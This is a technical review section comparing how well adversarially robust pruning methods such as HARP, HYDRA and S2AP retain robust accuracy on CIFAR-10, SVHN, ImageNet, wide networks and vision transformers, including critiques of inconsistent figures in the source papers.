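Some robust accuracy scores rise as sparsity increases. RobustBird gains 1.3 points on ResNet-18 between 90 and 95 per cent sparsity, and HYDRA's VGG-16 at 90 per cent scores a point higher than its dense network. Variation between training runs is the simpler explanation, though removing weights might act as a mild regulariser. If the dense and pruned scores each have an independent uncertainty of 1 point, a retention near 90 per cent is uncertain by about 3 points. The difference between ADMM's 84 per cent retention and HYDRA's 83 is therefore too small to rank the two methods.

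HARP's robust accuracy on ResNet-18 falls by 4 points between the dense network and 90 per cent sparsity, then stays level up to 99 per cent, while its clean accuracy rises above the dense network's. Pruning alone is unlikely to cause this pattern. Switching the training loss from TRADES to plain adversarial training could, because TRADES tends to give higher robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy.

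There is some evidence that the benchmark's dense and pruned networks for HARP were trained with different losses. In their later S2AP tests, Piras and colleagues trained dense networks with TRADES, and two of these match the benchmark's dense networks for HARP to the second decimal in both clean and robust accuracy, so the benchmark's were probably trained with TRADES too. Its pruned networks seem more likely to have had plain adversarial training, because their scores are close to those in HARP's original tests with that loss. If so, the 92 per cent retention figure compares networks trained in two different ways.

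Two other sources report HARP results with the same loss before and after pruning. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 99 per cent sparsity.

| HARP results | ResNet-18, dense → pruned | Retention | VGG-16, dense → pruned | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests, plain adversarial training | 45.3 → 45.6 | 101% | 42.1 → 42.5 | 101% |
| Benchmark | 49.5 → 45.5 | 92% | 45.1 → 42.0 | 93% |
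| S2AP tests, TRADES | 49.4 → 42.2 | 86% | 45.1 → 41.4 | 92% |

In the S2AP tests, HARP loses almost no robust accuracy up to 95 per cent sparsity, then drops sharply. HYDRA loses more in the same tests, keeping 73 per cent of its robust accuracy on ResNet-18 and 74 per cent on VGG-16 at 99 per cent sparsity. The TRADES networks are more robust before pruning but slightly less robust after it, which suggests that a more robust dense network does not guarantee a more robust pruned one.

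HARP's own limit seems to lie somewhere above 99 per cent sparsity. Between 99 and 99.9 per cent, its VGG-16 with plain adversarial training lost about a quarter of its remaining robust accuracy under 10-step PGD. *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* reports similar losses with two other training methods. Robust accuracy fell from 48.0 to 34.6 per cent with TRADES and from 51.1 to 39.4 per cent with MART, a variant of adversarial training that gives extra weight to images the network gets wrong.

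### SVHN

The SVHN results for VGG-16 broadly agree with those for CIFAR-10. At 99 per cent sparsity, HARP retains 99 per cent of its dense robust accuracy, HYDRA 88 per cent, ADMM 86 per cent and PwoA 48 per cent. PwoA's robust accuracy is 21.5 per cent, barely above the 19.6 per cent that a network can score by always predicting the same class. FlyingBird has the highest robust accuracy, at 48.8 per cent, and outperforms all of the benchmark's dense networks.

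Retention can be misleading on its own, as the ADMM results show. At 95 per cent sparsity, ADMM's VGG-16 retains 98 per cent of its robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy drops from 79.0 to 52.2 per cent. AutoAttack succeeds on fewer than a fifth of the images that this network still classifies correctly, compared with nearly half for the CIFAR-10 version. Either the network now classifies only very easy images correctly, or AutoAttack is missing adversarial examples.

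On SVHN, ResNet-18's robust accuracy varies erratically with sparsity. FlyingBird goes from 39.8 per cent at 90 per cent sparsity to 47.4 at 95 and back to 41.8 at 99. HARP drops from 46.0 per cent at 95 per cent sparsity to 34.4 at 99, although its original tests gave 42.1 at 99. Those tests averaged over classes, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Several other SVHN networks are missing because training failed, so Piras and colleagues sensibly base their conclusions on CIFAR-10.

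### Robust accuracy compared with ordinary accuracy

The S2AP experiments also include HARP and HYDRA trained and pruned on a clean loss, without attacks, and a test on CIFAR-10 images with common corruptions such as noise and blur. The results show how three kinds of accuracy fall on ResNet-18 between 80 and 99 per cent sparsity when the original methods are used without S2AP.

| Measure | HARP, 80% → 99% | Kept | HYDRA, 80% → 99% | Kept |
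|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, ordinary training | 94.7 → 92.3 | 97% | 94.9 → 90.2 | 95% |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 72.5 → 68.5 | 94% | 71.8 → 65.4 | 91% |
| Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | 48.9 → 42.2 | 86% | 47.6 → 36.1 | 76% |

Robust accuracy falls furthest, both in points and as a share of its starting value, which fits the argument that robustness needs more capacity. For HARP, however, the relative comparison reverses if one counts errors instead of correct predictions. Its errors on clean images grow by 46 per cent, from 5.3 to 7.7 in a hundred, while its errors under attack grow by only 13 per cent. An ordinary classifier makes so few errors that a small loss of accuracy increases them by a large percentage.

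### ImageNet

All the networks so far classify small images into ten classes. Pruning does far more harm on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Sehwag and colleagues pruned ResNet-50 with HYDRA and measured robust accuracy with PGD at the easier bound of 4/255. The table also includes results from the benchmark and the S2AP tests.

| Tests | Method | Dense | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
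|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original HYDRA tests | Magnitude pruning | 32.0 | – | – | 19.6 | 9.8 |
| | HYDRA | 32.0 | – | – | 21.4 | 13.0 |
| Benchmark | HYDRA | – | – | 21.4 | 19.7 | 10.4 |
| | HARP | – | – | 23.4 | 22.9 | 12.6 |
| S2AP tests | HYDRA → with S2AP | 36.8 | 29.7 → 31.1 | 20.1 → 24.2 | 16.4 → 17.9 | 11.4 → 12.7 |
| | HARP → with S2AP | 36.8 | 33.0 → 34.6 | 24.1 → 25.6 | 21.1 → 22.1 | 12.9 → 15.8 |

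In HYDRA's original tests, the pruned ResNet-50 retains 67 per cent of the dense network's robust accuracy at 95 per cent sparsity and 41 per cent at 99 per cent. Under the same kind of attack, the VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 retains 94 and 80 per cent. ResNet-50 seems to need more weights because its task is harder. It retains less of its robust accuracy even though it has more weights left at 99 per cent sparsity, about 250,000 of its 25 million, compared with about 150,000 for the VGG-16.

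Much of the robust accuracy lost on ImageNet is due to lower clean accuracy. Pruning to 99 per cent sparsity with HYDRA reduces clean accuracy from 60.2 to 31.5 per cent, and the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack from 53 to 41 per cent. Even under attack, the correct class is often among the network's five highest scores. This happens for 61.1 per cent of images with the dense network and 31.2 per cent at 99 per cent sparsity, a retention of 51 per cent.

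HYDRA beats magnitude pruning by 1.8 points at 95 per cent sparsity and 3.2 at 99. HYDRA prunes in a single step, and it still did better when Sehwag and colleagues spread magnitude pruning over 20 steps. HARP leads HYDRA in both later sets of tests, by 3.2 and 4.7 points at 95 per cent sparsity but only 2.2 and 1.5 at 99. At the highest sparsity, then, keeping a different share of weights in each layer helps less here than it does on CIFAR-10.

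The training may partly explain this. To save time, HARP's ImageNet runs use "free" adversarial training, which repeats each batch four times and uses the same gradient for the attack step and the weight update. This gives a weaker attack than 10-step PGD. The runs also use only 5 passes for the mask search and 25 for fine-tuning, compared with 20 and 100 on CIFAR-10, although each pass covers about 26 times as many images.

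S2AP raises robust accuracy in all eight ImageNet comparisons, by 0.9 to 4.1 points. That is more than its usual gain on CIFAR-10, but fine-tuning with weight perturbation may again account for some of the improvement. At 99 per cent sparsity, S2AP also raises HARP's clean accuracy from 28.7 to 34.2 per cent.

The share of the dense network's robustness that these networks retain is harder to determine. The S2AP paper gives a bound of 8/255 for every robustness test and a dense score of 36.8 per cent, for a network taken from HARP's developers. But HARP's developers reported an AutoAttack score of 28.8 per cent for a dense ResNet-50 at the easier bound of 4/255. Doubling the bound cannot make a network more robust, so either the two scores come from different networks or the S2AP paper misstates the test. As reported, the S2AP figures imply that HARP retains 65 per cent of the dense network's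 robustness at 90 per cent sparsity and 35 per cent at 99 per cent sparsity, compared with 78 and 39 per cent in HARP's original tests. The benchmark reports neither a dense score nor a bound for ImageNet.

### Do wider networks lose less?

A wider network has more filters in each layer and so, presumably, more weights to spare. Sehwag and colleagues report that pruning 90 per cent of the weights lowered robust accuracy by only 0.3 points in WRN-28-10, compared with 1.4 points in WRN-28-4, which is less than half as wide.

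The 1.4 figure appears to be a mistake. In the paper's main results, WRN-28-4 loses 2.0 points, falling from 57.2 to 55.2 per cent, and 1.4 is HYDRA's lead over magnitude pruning at that sparsity. Correcting the figure would make the advantage of width larger, but no table in the paper supports the 0.3. Lee and colleagues also tested HYDRA in their MAD experiments. At 90 per cent sparsity, it lost 1.9 points under AutoAttack on WRN-28-10 and 1.8 on the much smaller ResNet-18.

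Comparing networks at equal sparsity also favours the wider one, because the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width. WRN-28-10 has about six times as many weights as WRN-28-4, so removing 90 per cent leaves 3.7 million, more than half as many as the unpruned WRN-28-4. When storage is fixed, it is more useful to compare networks with the same number of weights left. Ye and colleagues did this with ADMM and filter pruning, and found that the starting width made almost no difference to the result.

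Architecture may matter more than size. In HYDRA's results, WRN-28-4 at 99 per cent sparsity has about 61,000 weights left and 47.3 per cent robust accuracy under PGD, while VGG-16 at 95 per cent sparsity has about 765,000 weights left and 48.7 per cent. WRN-28-4 also tolerates pruning well in the S2AP tests. At 99 per cent sparsity, HYDRA retains 84 per cent of that network's robust accuracy, about 10 points more than for ResNet-18 or VGG-16, although both have more weights. HARP retains 89 per cent for WRN-28-4, 86 for ResNet-18 and 92 for VGG-16, so choosing the share of weights kept in each layer well removes most of the difference.

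Within one family, bigger networks are more robust at the same sparsity. On CIFAR-10 at 99 per cent sparsity, HYDRA reached robust accuracy of 41.6 per cent on ResNet-18, 44.4 on ResNet-34 and 45.3 on ResNet-50. Without scores for the dense networks, it is unclear whether the bigger networks lost less accuracy or started higher.

### Vision transformers

Vision transformers split an image into patches and let each patch use information from all the others, instead of sliding filters across the image. Piras and colleagues believed their S2AP experiments were the first to apply robustness-aware pruning to a vision transformer. They used a small one for CIFAR-10, with eight layers and 64 patches per image. Based on its stated dimensions, those layers contain about 14 million weights, close to VGG-16's total. HYDRA removed weights from every linear layer except the last, which produces the class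 scores.

| Sparsity | HYDRA, clean / robust | HYDRA with S2AP, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63.9 / 26.5 | 64.5 / 27.9 |
| 40% | 63.9 / 25.3 | 64.1 / 26.3 |
| 50% | 63.0 / 24.7 | 63.9 / 25.9 |

(The description of the experiment gives 60 per cent as the highest sparsity, but the results stop at 50.)

HYDRA's network, a transformer, loses 7 per cent of its robust accuracy between 20 and 50 per cent sparsity. In the same series of tests, ResNet-18 loses only about 4 per cent between the dense network and 80 per cent sparsity, so the transformer seems to tolerate pruning less well. But it is a poor example to judge by, because at 20 per cent sparsity it classifies only 64 per cent of clean images correctly, compared with 82 per cent for the dense ResNet-18. There is no score for the dense transformer, so it is unclear how much of that gap existed before pruning. Small transformers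 often do badly when trained on only 50,000 images.

HYDRA also prunes every layer by the same proportion, which is the wrong choice for convolutional networks at high sparsity and may be wrong for transformers too. Piras and colleagues left out HARP because the per-layer pruning rates it learns don't carry over directly to a transformer's structure.

Starting from a transformer pretrained on ImageNet would avoid the shortage of training images. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) does this with a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and a Swin transformer, a related design, fine-tuned on SVHN. Both use a group lasso, a penalty that pushes all the weights of a neuron towards zero together. The results follow the same pattern as the paper's other experiments, in both accuracy and the gap between robust and ordinary loss. The experiments vary the strength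 of the penalty instead of aiming for a set sparsity, so they don't give a retention figure comparable to HYDRA's or HARP's. Pruning the same pretrained transformers to 90 per cent sparsity with a learned mask, and attacking them before and after, would give one.
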